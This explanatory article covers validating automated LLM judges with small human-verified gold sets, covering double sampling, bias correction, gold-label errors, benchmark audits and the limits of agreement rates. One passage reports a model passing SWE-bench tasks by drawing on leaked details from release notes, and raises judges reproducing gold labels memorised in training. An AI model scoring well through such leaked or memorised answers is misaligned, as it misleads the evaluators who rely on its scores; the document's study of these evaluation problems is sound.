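# Using a small verified gold set to trust large automated label sets in evaluation

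## How a small verified set is made to vouch for a large automated one

Evaluations of language models depend on labels that record whether each response was correct, harmful, or better than another response. The evaluator then reports an average, such as the share of harmful responses. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so evaluators often have another language model or a simpler classifier do most of the labelling, and have people check only a small part. They accept the rest of the automated labels because the model or classifier did well on the part that people checked.

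The *gold set* is a small set of items whose labels humans have verified and which the evaluator treats as the reference. The *automated tier* is the large set of items labelled only by the *judge*, a language model or classifier. The judge also labels the gold items, without access to the human labels, and the evaluator counts how often it is wrong and in which direction. The automated tier has no human labels to check against, so the evaluator has to use the judge's errors on the gold set as evidence about its errors there.

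### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example, an automated judge labels 100,000 responses from one model and flags 9% of them as harmful. The evaluator randomly selects 500 of those responses as a gold set and has humans label them.

| Human label | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Harmless | 20 | 455 | 475 |
| Total | 40 | 460 | 500 |

Humans found 25 harmful responses among the 500 gold items, and the judge caught 20 of them. Its *sensitivity*, the share of actual positives (here, harmful responses) that it labels positive, is 20/25, or 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of actual negatives that it labels negative, is 455/475, or about 95.8%. *Youden's J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or about 0.76. J is one for a perfect judge and zero for a judge no better than chance. It is also zero for a judge that labels everything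 negative, since its specificity is one and its sensitivity is zero. The *agreement rate*, the share of gold items on which the judge and humans give the same label, is 475/500, or 95%.

Those figures describe how the judge treats single items, but the error in an average depends on whether the mistakes cancel. Here they don't, because the judge raised 20 false alarms and missed only 5 harmful responses. It flagged 8% of the gold set, while humans found 5% harmful. The *judge bias*, the average judge label minus the average true label, is therefore three percentage points on the gold set. If the bias is the same on the other responses, the *naive estimate* of 9%, which is the uncorrected average of the automated labels, is well above the true rate, even though the judge agrees with humans 95% of the time.

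### Where the idea comes from

Survey statisticians worked on this problem long before language models existed. Jerzy Neyman's 1938 paper on double sampling grew out of a question asked after a lecture he gave in 1937 at the Graduate School of the US Department of Agriculture (Kuusela, *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations*, 2011). Suppose an agency wants the average of a quantity that is expensive to measure, and a related quantity is cheap to measure. The agency records only the cheap quantity for a large sample, and uses it to define groups and estimate each group's share of the population. It then measures the expensive quantity for a small sample drawn from within the groups, and weights the group averages by the shares. If an expensive measurement costs A, a cheap one costs B, and the budget is C, the small sample size m and the large sample size N must satisfy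 A × m + B × N = C. Neyman's theory gives the values of m and N that minimize the estimate's variance, or expected squared error.

Double sampling, which splits a budget between costly and cheap measurements, does not always give a lower variance than spending it all on costly ones. In one example from *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics and Probability* (Neyman, 1952), the cheap measurement costs a quarter as much as the costly one. The best split buys 89 costly and 144 cheap measurements, and its variance is nearly 6% larger than that of the 125 costly measurements the same money would buy. If the cheap measurement instead costs a fortieth as much, with the population unchanged, the best split buys 111 costly and 560 cheap measurements, and using only costly measurements gives a variance more than 46% higher. Neyman concluded that one cannot tell which method will be more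 efficient without some prior knowledge of the population. *Note on the double sampling method* (Kono, 1950) adds that, for normally distributed quantities, double sampling has no advantage if the cheap and costly quantities are uncorrelated. It likewise has no advantage if an automated judge's labels are unrelated to the human labels.

An early national application was the American count of the unemployed in the late 1930s, which Kuusela also describes. The government sent a questionnaire to every household and asked the unemployed to register. Some statisticians distrusted a voluntary register and persuaded the administration to add a check. Mail carriers interviewed every household on randomly chosen postal routes covering two percent of the population and matched the interviews with the returned forms. Statisticians could then scale the whole register by the ratio they found on those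 routes. Double sampling later became routine in official statistics, and *Double sampling* (Hidiroglou, 2002) reports that several national statistical agencies use it.

In Neyman's theory, the cheap quantity measures a different characteristic from the costly one, so it cannot be an erroneous measurement of the costly one. The unemployment register, by contrast, was a fallible record of what officials wanted to know, as is a judge's label. Evans, Guttman and colleagues trace the statistics of such fallible classifications to Bross, who showed in 1954 that correcting an observed proportion requires both the false positive and the false negative rate. From 1970, Tenenbein proposed estimating these rates by double sampling. The analyst classifies a large sample with a cheap device that sometimes makes mistakes, classifies a subsample with an expensive device that is always correct, and estimates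 the true proportion from both. Tenenbein also worked out how large each sample should be to reach a given precision at the lowest cost. The modern design is the same, with a language model as the cheap device and a panel of human annotators as the expensive one, and it also assumes that the expensive device makes no mistakes.

The vocabulary comes largely from medicine. The biostatistician Jacob Yerushalmy introduced the terms sensitivity and specificity in 1947. Physicians measure both by comparing a test with a reference standard, which they have also called a gold standard since 1979. A gold standard is usually the best test available under reasonable conditions, and it can still be wrong. Researchers in language processing adopted the term for their text collections. People annotate a gold standard corpus, while software annotates a silver standard corpus, often with the output of several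 programs merged. A corpus can be called silver regardless of how many of its labels are right.

Language models came into use as judges in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) took human evaluation as the gold standard and tested whether a strong model could replace it for open-ended conversation, where no answer key exists. It compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with about 3,000 votes from experts and 3,000 from the public on which of two chatbot answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another, and the paper recommended such judges as a scalable substitute. It also reported faults that an overall agreement rate does not show. When given two very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 reached a consistent verdict in only 65%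 of cases. On ten mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution. GPT-4 is now several generations old and these scores are out of date, but later evaluators have been justified in the same way, by measuring their agreement with human judgments.

Training on noisy labels and organising a data warehouse involve similar terms but different practices. Developers who train a model on noisy labels also start with many cheap, partly wrong labels, but they judge the result by how well the trained model performs on a separate test. Training can average out many random mistakes. In an evaluation, the labels themselves are the result, so a systematic mistake in them directly affects the reported figure. Data engineers use bronze, silver and gold for the layers of a data warehouse that hold raw records, cleaned records and tables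 ready for analysts. A table reaches the gold layer when a pipeline has processed it, even if nobody has checked any of its entries against the truth, so being in the gold layer doesn't mean the data is accurate.

### Three uses of a gold set

An evaluator can use a gold set to decide whether to approve the judge, and then rely on the judge's labels alone. Zheng and colleagues made their comparison for this purpose. In the constructed example, an evaluator who required 90% agreement would approve the judge and report that 9% of responses are harmful. The gold labels would not affect that figure, so it would still contain the bias they revealed. With 100,000 responses, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 8.8% to 9.2%, because it accounts only for chance in sampling, while the gold set indicates an error of three percentage points. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*,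 Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) warn that treating machine predictions as the truth produces this kind of narrow interval around the wrong value.

The gold labels can instead stay in the calculation and correct the judge's average. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), the method that Song and colleagues review, adds the mean difference between gold and judge labels to the automated average. The older Rogan-Gladen estimator uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. With either method, the evaluator reports a *corrected estimate*. The judge doesn't have to be as good as it does under approval. Song and colleagues stress that PPI remains valid however poor the predictions are, provided its other assumptions hold, because bad predictions only fail to make the estimate more precise. Correction does not identify which individual labels are wrong, so it doesn't help an evaluator who wants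 to publish a list of harmful responses.

A gold set can also help decide which items humans must label. In the example, half of the judge's flags are wrong (20 of 40), compared with about 1% of its passes (5 of 460). The evaluator might therefore have people reread all 9,000 flagged responses and keep the judge's labels for the other 91,000. This would remove most of the false alarms, but it would not find the cases the judge missed. There would be nearly a thousand of those if the judge's passes were wrong at the same rate as in the gold set.

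### The argument for trust

All three uses extend what the evaluator saw on 500 items to 100,000. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The gold labels are correct.
2. The judge's measured performance suffices for the purpose.
3. The gold set is large enough to measure that performance.
4. The gold items represent the automated tier.
5. The judge's errors do not change afterwards.

If all five premises hold, the evaluator may trust the automated labels, or the figure computed from them, for the purpose for which performance was measured. Each premise can fail separately, and fixing one seldom fixes another.

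All of the evaluator's measurements assume that the gold labels are correct. If 5 of the 20 apparent false alarms were actually harmful and the human annotators missed it, the harmful share of the gold set would be 6% instead of 5%, and the judge's sensitivity would be 25/30, about 83%, instead of 80%. The comparison would have counted five of the judge's correct labels as errors. The table of counts would not reveal this, because it records only that the judge and the humans disagreed.

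How well a judge must perform depends on how its labels are used. If the labels are reported uncorrected, the judge's bias must be small. If they will be corrected, they need only be related closely enough to the human labels to be useful, as Kono already required. For routing, the judge's errors must be concentrated in kinds of items that the evaluator can recognise. The judge must also be tested on items that were not used to build it. Song and colleagues call using the same data for training and correction "double-dipping", and in their experiment on housing prices it produced confidence intervals that were too narrow. An evaluator who rewrites a judge's instructions until they fit the 500 gold items, and then reports the judge's score on those items, risks the same problem.

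The gold set in the example is half a percent of the tier, which is not a problem in itself. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field on Statistics Canada's website, notes that statisticians recognised early that precision depends mainly on the size of the sample and hardly on the fraction of the population it covers. But only 25 of the 500 gold items are harmful. Sensitivity depends on those 25 alone, so one more miss would lower it by four percentage points, from 80% to 76%, while one more false alarm would lower specificity by only about a fifth of a point. The rarer the thing an evaluator looks for, the less a gold set's total size indicates how well it measures the judge's ability to find it.

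Song and colleagues formally require the labelled and unlabelled items to come from the same population, since otherwise the errors on the labelled items cannot correct those on the rest. Drawing the labelled items at random from the full set ensures this. Sample size cannot make up for a mismatch, so an evaluator would learn little about a judge's errors on long Korean conversations from five thousand short English ones. The evaluator can partly check for a mismatch without more human labels by comparing how often the judge flags items in each tier. At a rate of 9%, one would expect 45 flags in a random 500, give or take about six, so the 40 in the example are within the expected range. A large gap would have suggested a mismatch, but a small gap is weaker evidence that the tiers match, because a judge can flag two kinds of text equally often and still be wrong about one of them far more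 often.

The assumption that the judge's errors are stable matters little while the evaluator works with one finished batch. The judge has already labelled the 100,000 responses, so its errors are fixed, and the gold set is a random sample of those same responses. The assumption starts to matter when the evaluator applies the same 80% and 95.8% to next month's responses, to a new version of the evaluated model, or to a judge that its supplier has since updated. The 500 human labels may still be correct, but the figures calculated from them describe how the earlier judge performed on the earlier responses.

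## Whether the gold labels are correct

A verifier can make a labeling mistake that a more careful look would have caught. Competent people can also disagree about an item however carefully they look at it, and a label can be right about something other than what the evaluator wants to measure. More checking removes some of the mistakes, but it can't settle real disagreements or fix labels that measure the wrong thing.

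### Mistakes that survive verification

Benchmarks give some of the best evidence on how many mistakes remain after careful verification. They test models directly instead of checking a judge, but their answer keys are comparable to gold labels because people verified them once and evaluators then treated them as the truth.

In SWE-bench, a model is given a software project's code and a description of a problem that the project's developers once fixed, and it must change the code to solve the problem. The change is graded with tests the model can't see. Many of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI, in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers examined each task separately, and OpenAI discarded the task if any of them found a serious flaw in the description or the tests. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI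 released 500 of the remainder as SWE-bench Verified.

Despite that strict rule, many faulty tasks got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests imported a function by a name that wasn't in the task description, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had assorted faults.

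OpenAI audited tasks that a model tended to fail, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of the 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The sample would also seldom include tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions, because those tasks are easier to pass.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Deng and Da (2025) had described all its tasks as human-verified in *SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after the audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgment.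 This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In another review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. The engineers also named overly lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they don't show how many faulty tasks the filter missed, or how often the engineers would have judged a task faulty after the filter had cleared it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a separate audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Unsolvable tasks are a narrower category than faulty ones, because a task with lax tests can still be solved.

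FrontierMath shows how far a second check can underestimate the number of errors in a benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI built it from original, very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, with human review still to come. The June release, documented in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The benchmark had changed since 2024, but if the early version was as faulty as the later one, the second reviewers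 caught only about one error in eight.

The faults mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version and that the ranking of models stayed similar. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists an earlier correction to a public problem that had an error in its statement. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written but were marked wrong because their answers didn't match the answer key.

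Such errors survive partly because a reviewer reading a test has to imagine every correct solution it might reject. The 2024 reviewers of SWE-bench were not necessarily experts in the projects involved. The filter in the SWE-Bench Pro audit could draw on models' attempts, and OpenAI argues that capable models now make such flaws much easier to find. Failures also attracted less suspicion in 2024, when GPT-4o solved a third of SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, which left about 95 failed tasks, few enough that 82 faulty ones were hard to overlook.

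### Independent and shared errors

Suppose every item is labeled either harmful or harmless, a judge mislabels 4% of items, and the gold labels are wrong on 3%. When both are wrong about an item, they agree, because there is only one wrong label. They therefore disagree on 4% plus 3% of items, minus twice the share on which both are wrong.

| Relation between the errors | Both wrong | Disagreement | Agreement rate |
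|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same item | 0% | 7% | 93% |
| Independent | 0.12% | 6.8% | 93.2% |
| Half of the gold errors shared | 1.5% | 4% | 96% |
| All of the gold errors shared | 3% | 1% | 99% |

The judge's real error rate is 4% in every row. It appears to be 6.8% when errors are independent, which leads the evaluator to underrate the judge, and 1% when errors are fully shared. The evaluator can't tell which case applies from the agreement rate alone.

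Gold-label mistakes that are independent of the judge's mistakes distort the evaluation more as the judge improves. If the judge's error rate falls to 1% while the gold labels' stays at 3%, the two disagree on 3.9% of items, and the gold label is wrong in three quarters of those cases. The problem is worse for rare categories. If 500 of 10,000 responses are harmful and annotators mislabel 3% of both the harmful and the harmless ones, they miss 15 harmful responses and wrongly mark 285 harmless ones as harmful. The gold set then contains 770 items labeled harmful, only 485 of which are. A perfect judge would flag those 485 but not the other 285, so its measured sensitivity would be 63%.

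Prediction-powered inference removes the judge's bias from the automated average but leaves any bias in the gold labels. In the constructed example, subtracting the judge's measured bias of three points from the automated 9% gives 6%. If the annotators had missed five harmful responses among the 500 gold items, the measured bias should have been two points and the corrected estimate 7%, so the full one-point error in the gold labels carries over to the result.

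Adding automated labels would not shrink that error, and neither would adding gold labels from annotators with the same tendency. Both would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. Mistakes in opposite directions fully cancel only when they are equally numerous, and when harmful responses are rare, annotators have many more chances to mislabel a harmless response than a harmful one. With the 3% error rates above, the correction would raise a perfect judge's accurate estimate of 5% to 7.7%.

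### When people repeat the judge's mistakes

Fully shared errors can arise from an ordinary way of working, in which annotators see the judge's label first and correct it where necessary. Suppose the judge errs on 4% of items, and the annotators fix one mistake in four and introduce none of their own. The gold labels are then wrong on 3% of items, all of them errors shared with the judge, and the judge's measured error is 1%. The less carefully the annotators read, the better the judge looks, up to 100% agreement if they accept every label.

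Human labelers and an automated judge can make the same errors even if the labelers never see the judge's verdict. A fluent wrong answer may persuade both, or both may follow the same badly worded instructions or consult the same faulty reference answer. A model may also have seen the gold labels in its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company's auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the project's release notes. A judge that had learned the gold labels in training could similarly reproduce a wrong label and be scored as correct.

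Blind double labelling prevents the first of these problems and reduces ordinary slips. Two people label each item without seeing the judge's label or each other's, and a third decides where they differ. If each errs independently on 3% of items, they differ on 5.8%, or about 29 of 500, and both are wrong on only 0.09%, less than one item in 500. The evaluator can also estimate how often each person errs from how often they differ. This takes about 1,030 labels instead of 500. But if 2% of the items mislead both annotators in the same way, about ten wrong labels remain in the gold set, because the third person only sees items where the two differ. FrontierMath's second reviews suggest that many such errors can remain when the items are hard.

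Evaluators can save money by having another person recheck only the items where the judge and a single annotator disagree. With the error rates in the table and a rechecker who is always right, this reduces the gold error rate from 3% to 0.12% if the judge's and annotator's errors are independent. If the errors are fully shared, the rate stays at 3%, because the recheck covers the 1% of items where the annotator was right and skips the 3% where both were wrong. The rechecker therefore also has to check a random sample of the items where the judge and annotator agree.

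The engineers in the SWE-Bench Pro audit formed a judgment from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at the automated analysis. This order is a sensible compromise because it keeps the analysis from influencing their first judgment but still lets them use evidence it found.

### Items on which competent people disagree

Evaluators often collect several ratings per gold item and keep the most common one as the gold label. A three-to-two vote then produces the same label as a unanimous vote, and a judge that agrees with the two dissenters loses as much credit as one that contradicts all five annotators. Majority labels can also shift averages. If 35% of annotators would call each of 100 borderline comments toxic, the toxicity rate is 35% across individual ratings but zero across majority labels.

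Some information disappears even earlier, when the annotator has to pick one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which one person may find several answers reasonable, because context is missing or because a word such as "toxic" lacks an exact definition. Suppose 20% of annotators would accept only "toxic" for a comment, 50% only "not toxic", and 30% either answer. If those 30% split evenly when forced to choose, the result is 35% "toxic" and 65% "not toxic". A second comment, for which 35% would accept only "toxic" and 65% only "not toxic", gives the same result, although half of the annotators would accept "toxic" for the first comment and only 35% for the second. A moderator who wants to remove comments that at least half of the annotators could reasonably call toxic would remove only the first,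 but couldn't tell the two apart from the forced answers.

Guerdan and colleagues proved that forced answers determine raters' underlying views only if the instructions cover items where both answers seem reasonable, for example with a "maybe" option. They then tested the effect in practice on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity, with eight commercial language models as judges. They picked the best judge by various measures of agreement with humans, and compared it with the judge that did best at filtering content or at estimating how common a property was. On toxicity, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when measured against forced answers, but Mistral Small ranked first when measured against all the answers that people would accept, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions. On the fluency of summaries,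 choosing the judge by one common measure added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent texts.

These figures depend on a simulation because the existing datasets contained only forced human answers. The researchers had to assume how often a person who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They varied that probability over the range they had measured in the judges, which on summary fluency ran from 0.1 to 0.53. The 30% is therefore a plausible bad case, and nobody has measured how often it occurs. When the probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3, choosing judges by comparing the full spread of forced answers worked nearly as well as the researchers' own method. Measures based on majority labels did worse even when the probability was low.

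They first recommend writing instructions that settle the unclear cases in advance. Where that is impossible, annotators should mark every answer they find reasonable. An evaluator who already has forced answers can collect both kinds of answer for a small part of the gold set. In the experiments, 100 such items did almost as well as complete data. If only forced answers are available, comparing the spread of human and judge ratings is usually better than comparing majority labels. An adjudicator can give each ambiguous item a single label, but that label records only how the adjudicator resolved the ambiguity.

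### Right about the wrong thing

In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health released ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) describe in *ChestX-ray8* how they used software to extract the labels from the reports radiologists had written for the patients' doctors, and nobody read the images specifically to label them. The team checked the software against reports that people had annotated, and the documentation gave an expected accuracy of over 90%.

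Researchers used the labels to train and test programs that read the images. In *Exploring Large-scale Public Medical Image Datasets* (2020), the radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner therefore compared labels with images. She measured what share of the images labelled with a finding actually showed it. For most findings, this share was 10 to 30% lower than the documentation had indicated.

The original check was a sound test of whether the software had interpreted the reports correctly. But a report doesn't fully describe an image. The doctor who writes it is answering another doctor's question, knows the patient's history, and may leave out a finding that everyone involved already knows about. The doctor may also name a disease because of symptoms that no X-ray shows. So a label can match the report perfectly and still be wrong about the image. Having ten more people annotate the reports would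 have raised confidence in the labels without uncovering this problem, because finding it required going back to the images.

Some faulty tests in SWE-bench have the same origin. Developers write a software project's tests to validate one particular change, as OpenAI notes, but a benchmark then uses them to decide whether any change solves the problem. A test that requires a particular function name correctly checks whether new code fits the original fix, but it also rejects working code that uses a different name.

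### Tasks too hard for people to verify

All these checks assume that somebody can recognise a correct answer. In research mathematics, that is now difficult. First Proof, a challenge set by 11 mathematicians in February 2026, consisted of ten unpublished research problems. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI relied on expert feedback to judge six of its models' proofs very likely correct, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of them. In the organisers' own trials, AI systems had produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten problems, and two held up under expert review. Scientific American reported that paid experts graded the proofs for a later round in two days, work that usually takes half a year or more.

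Such work is also appearing faster than people can read it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model, and mathematicians still have to assess them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reports that OpenAI has since withdrawn three, all from the group without a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

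Lean can check a proof without relying on a human reader, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. If it doesn't, Lean may verify a valid proof of a different problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a benchmark of 68 open problems. An existing project supplied 50 of the formal statements, and AI wrote the other 18. Those 18 passed Epoch's initial review, but Epoch warns that they may contain errors.

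When no formal check exists and people can't judge an answer as a whole, they may still be able to judge a small claim about it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark on this idea and tests it on mathematics with eight language models. One model writes a question and an answer, and the other models try to find a specific error in that answer, such as a counterexample or a faulty step. If they fail, the question enters the benchmark, and another model's answer to it counts as correct unless someone can establish an error in that too. A panel of models rules on each alleged error, and people decide only when the panel is split.

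The resulting scores were stable and correlated with those from conventional benchmarks. Marro and colleagues caution, however, that while a confirmed error proves an answer wrong, an unrefuted answer has only survived these particular critics. Their procedure can also miss errors that the whole panel shares, because no human reviews a unanimous verdict. A strict gold set would have to exclude such answers, leaving only items easy enough for people to verify. A judge's record on those items is weak evidence of how it performs on the hard items left in the automated tier.

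## What agreement with the gold set shows

Most evaluators who use a gold set to approve a judge compare the judge's agreement rate with a threshold or with the rate at which humans agree with one another. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calls this practice ad hoc because evaluators typically offer little more than an agreement figure to justify replacing human ratings.

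### How evaluators approve a judge

Published recommendations range from a few dozen to a couple of hundred human labels. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends that experts label 30 to 50 samples and revise their criteria until they agree well enough with each other. The guide measures this with *Cohen's kappa*, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Kappa is zero at chance level and one for perfect agreement, and the guide's minimum is 0.61. The guide then recommends a final test of the judge on 15 to 20 new samples. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure. They reserve 40 to 45% of these for a single final test, ideally with 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures.

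Chrome for Developers also suggests that experts save time by correcting labels a language model has drafted. This can hide the judge's mistakes if the judge or a similar model writes the drafts.

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports a larger check, in which a judge and trained annotators gave the same label on 3,685 of 3,864 items (95.4%). All of the items concerned responses from one model. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses agreement among annotators as the benchmark for its judge. On 90 items, the annotators agreed with one another 88.9% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time.

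OpenAI also checked the grader of HealthBench, its test of medical answers, against physicians. The benchmark has 5,000 scenarios and 48,000 scoring criteria, and GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a response meets. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data behind the check, which contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response met one of 34 criteria. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and the model.

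GPT-4.1 also had a *macro F1* of 0.709. The F1 score for a label combines how often the judge is right when it uses that label with the share of true cases it finds, and macro F1 averages the scores for the two labels. The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of their judgments, so a grader that always answered "met" would have matched 77% of them but had a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

### The case for relying on an approved judge

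Once approved, an automated judge can label a million responses almost as easily as a thousand, and it can be more consistent than a succession of human panels. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, warn that a result from one small panel of physicians may not hold with another. They trained a judge on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task, and the judge reproduced the main findings of five published medical studies without new human grading.

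Comparing the judge with humans also makes sense on subjective tasks. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) argues that it is unreasonable to expect a judge to agree with raters more than the raters agree with each other. A fixed threshold of 90% would reject every judge and most humans on such a task.

Bias may not matter if the evaluator only wants to compare systems. If a judge adds three percentage points to every system's score, the ranking and the differences between scores stay the same.

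These arguments apply at most to the task on which the evaluator checked the judge. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human judgments. GPT-4o, one of the strongest, reached a kappa of 0.84 on a test of instruction following. On the factual consistency of summaries it reached 0.72, close to the 0.74 of a single human rater. On one set of conversations rated for safety its kappa was −0.24, worse than chance, although human raters reached only 0.27. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the poor results on safety partly to the models' guardrails. Newer judges may do better, but the recommendation to check a judge against human labels for the particular task applies to them too.

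### What a given agreement rate allows

False alarms and misses both lower the agreement rate, but they push an average in opposite directions. Let *b* be the true share of positives, *p* the judge's sensitivity and *q* its specificity. Then:

Agreement rate = b × p + (1 − b) × q

Judge bias = (1 − b) × (1 − q) − b × (1 − p)

The bias is the share of all items that are false alarms minus the share that are misses, while agreement falls by the sum of the two shares. The judge in the constructed example, with 20 false alarms and 5 misses, can therefore agree with humans 95% of the time and still have a bias of three points. With 12 false alarms and 13 misses, agreement would still be 95%, but the bias would be almost zero.

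Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that an agreement rate of r permits a bias of 1 − r in either direction, which occurs when all the mistakes are of one kind. An upward bias that large requires a true rate of at most r, and a downward one requires a true rate of at least 1 − r. In the example, one judge could catch all 25 harmful responses but raise 25 false alarms, and report a rate of 10%. Another could flag nothing and report zero. Both would agree with the humans 95% of the time. That level of agreement limits the bias to five percentage points, which is useless when the true rate is itself 5%.

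A larger gold set doesn't narrow this range, because it only measures r more precisely. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, the judge and annotators differed on 179 items, which would move the average by 4.6 points if all the differences went the same way. The evaluator has to count the two kinds of mistake separately, which takes no extra labels.

### Human-level agreement with a different average

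Two people can disagree often and still arrive at nearly the same average. The HealthBench physicians split on 22.5% of cases, but Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the labels. Few of the physicians were consistently strict or lenient, so their disagreements would mostly cancel over many cases. A judge could disagree with them just as often but nearly always in the same direction, which would shift the average. Comparing agreement rates can't show which kind of disagreement is present.

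Buckley and colleagues found that a model's rate of agreement with physicians did not show whether its average score would match theirs. On emergency-room cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 91% of the time, and physicians agreed with one another 88% of the time, but Claude's scores averaged 82% and the physicians' averaged 78%. On a set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians only 68% of the time, but its scores and theirs both averaged 74%. Subtracting four points from Claude's scores would not correct them everywhere, because on another set of cases Claude's scores averaged 71% and the physicians' averaged 88%.

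The result also depends on which human is the reference. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on the same 50 items. Adding more judges would not have revealed this, since judges can agree with one another and share a leniency.

Human-level agreement can also be low. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.395 between humans on 30 items, and 0.405 to 0.469 between humans and the judge. The judge agreed with the humans at least as well as they agreed with each other, but Chrome for Developers' rule would have required the experts to revise their criteria before testing any judge.

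### Whether bias cancels between systems

Dorner and colleagues agree that a constant bias leaves rankings intact. But the bias can vary between systems even when the agreement rate, r, is the same for all of them. It could be 1 − r upward for one system and 1 − r downward for another, so the order is guaranteed only for systems whose true scores differ by more than 2 × (1 − r). At 95% agreement, this is ten points. Leading models often differ by only one or two points, and guaranteeing their order from agreement alone would require a rate above 99% for each model.

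This is a worst case, but Dorner and colleagues also found distorted rankings with real models. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and gave a model a point each time its answer matched the judge's. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, which answers 79% of the questions correctly, the order of the ten leading models of July 2024 changed considerably. GPT-4, which answers 84% correctly, also badly distorted a ranking that included Claude Sonnet and two invented models, made by correcting enough of Claude's mistakes to raise its accuracy by 5 and 10 points.

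The distortion arises because a model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. For example, a judge might be right on 84% of a set of two-choice questions, and two models might be right on all of those and some others. The first model has a true accuracy of 88%. It matches the judge on the 84% and on the 12% where both are wrong, so it scores 96%. The second has a true accuracy of 94%. Both it and the judge are wrong on only 6% of the questions, so it scores 90% and ranks below the less accurate model. Dorner and colleagues proved that such a judge completely reverses the order of any set of two-choice classifiers that are right wherever it is right.

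This mechanism is strongest when the judge has to solve the task itself. An answer key reduces the dependence. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong mathematics answers when it had a reference solution.

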